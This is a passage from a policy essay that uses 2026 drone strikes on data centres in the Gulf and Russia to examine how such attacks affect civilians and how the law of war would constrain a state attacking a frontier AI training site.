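No state has yet attacked a data centre to stop a frontier training run, but two wars in 2026 showed how attacks on data centres affect the people who depend on them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the attacks in both wars.

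In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data and services hosted exclusively at two of the sites. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

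After a halt, a developer that keeps its latest checkpoint in another region would recover as those customers did. One that keeps everything in a single building might lose the work for good, but few developers are likely to take that chance after the Gulf strikes. Small customers who couldn't afford a second copy may lose the most.

In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, a large Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. People across Russia had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating the streets. At least two of the sites handled both everyday cloud services and AI. A few days later, Ukraine hit another data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

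The Council on Foreign Relations expects these strikes to set Russian AI back further, because the Yandex sites held supercomputers with American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. It expects almost no effect on the global race, since Russia was already as much as three to five years behind by one Russian university's estimate. This suggests that an attack does the most lasting harm to a country that can't buy new chips, and such a country is unlikely to be training the most dangerous model. The United States could replace its losses much more easily.

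Fear of further attacks has made insurance for data centres in the Gulf more expensive, and the Emirates are reportedly reviewing plans for a huge AI campus that Iran has threatened. If threats alone can discourage construction, a government might slow a project without bombing it. But investors may move the next data centre to a country where it would be harder to attack.

### Civilian users and the law of war

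A strike on a foreign data centre would normally begin an armed conflict, so the attacker would also have to obey the rules on how states fight, which apply whether or not it had a right to start the war. It may attack only military objectives. A data centre with both military and civilian users can be one if it contributes effectively to military action.

A site used for frontier training might not meet that condition. If a company is training a commercial assistant, its data centre may contribute nothing to its country's armed forces, and the possibility that the model will one day kill everyone is not a contribution to military action. Lawyers do count an object's intended future use, so a model meant for the army could make the site a target. Oddly, the law would then protect a dangerous commercial run better than a harmless military one. An attacker that could not accept this would have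 to argue for a new rule, and any rule broad enough to cover dangerous research would also expose many laboratories to attack.

If the site is a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This differs from the calculation of expected deaths, because the attacker can't count the distant chance of preventing extinction as a military advantage. It must count expected civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian property. Most lawyers include foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients whose hospital loses its records, though they disagree about how indirect the harm can be. Inconvenience usually doesn't count, so a week without email would carry little legal weight even if it affected millions of people.

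The attacker also has to take precautions, such as choosing a method or a time that would harm fewer civilians. If it knew which hall held the training chips, it could disable only that hall. Warning the hospitals beforehand would help them switch to other systems, but it would also warn the developer to copy its latest checkpoint. A cyber operation that deleted the checkpoint and left the machines running might harm almost no civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an object, and therefore about whether these rules protect the model's weights.

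The host government has duties as well. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in wartime. A host could keep military work and frontier training away from the data centres that hospitals and payment systems rely on. Even if it failed to, the attacker would owe civilians the same care.
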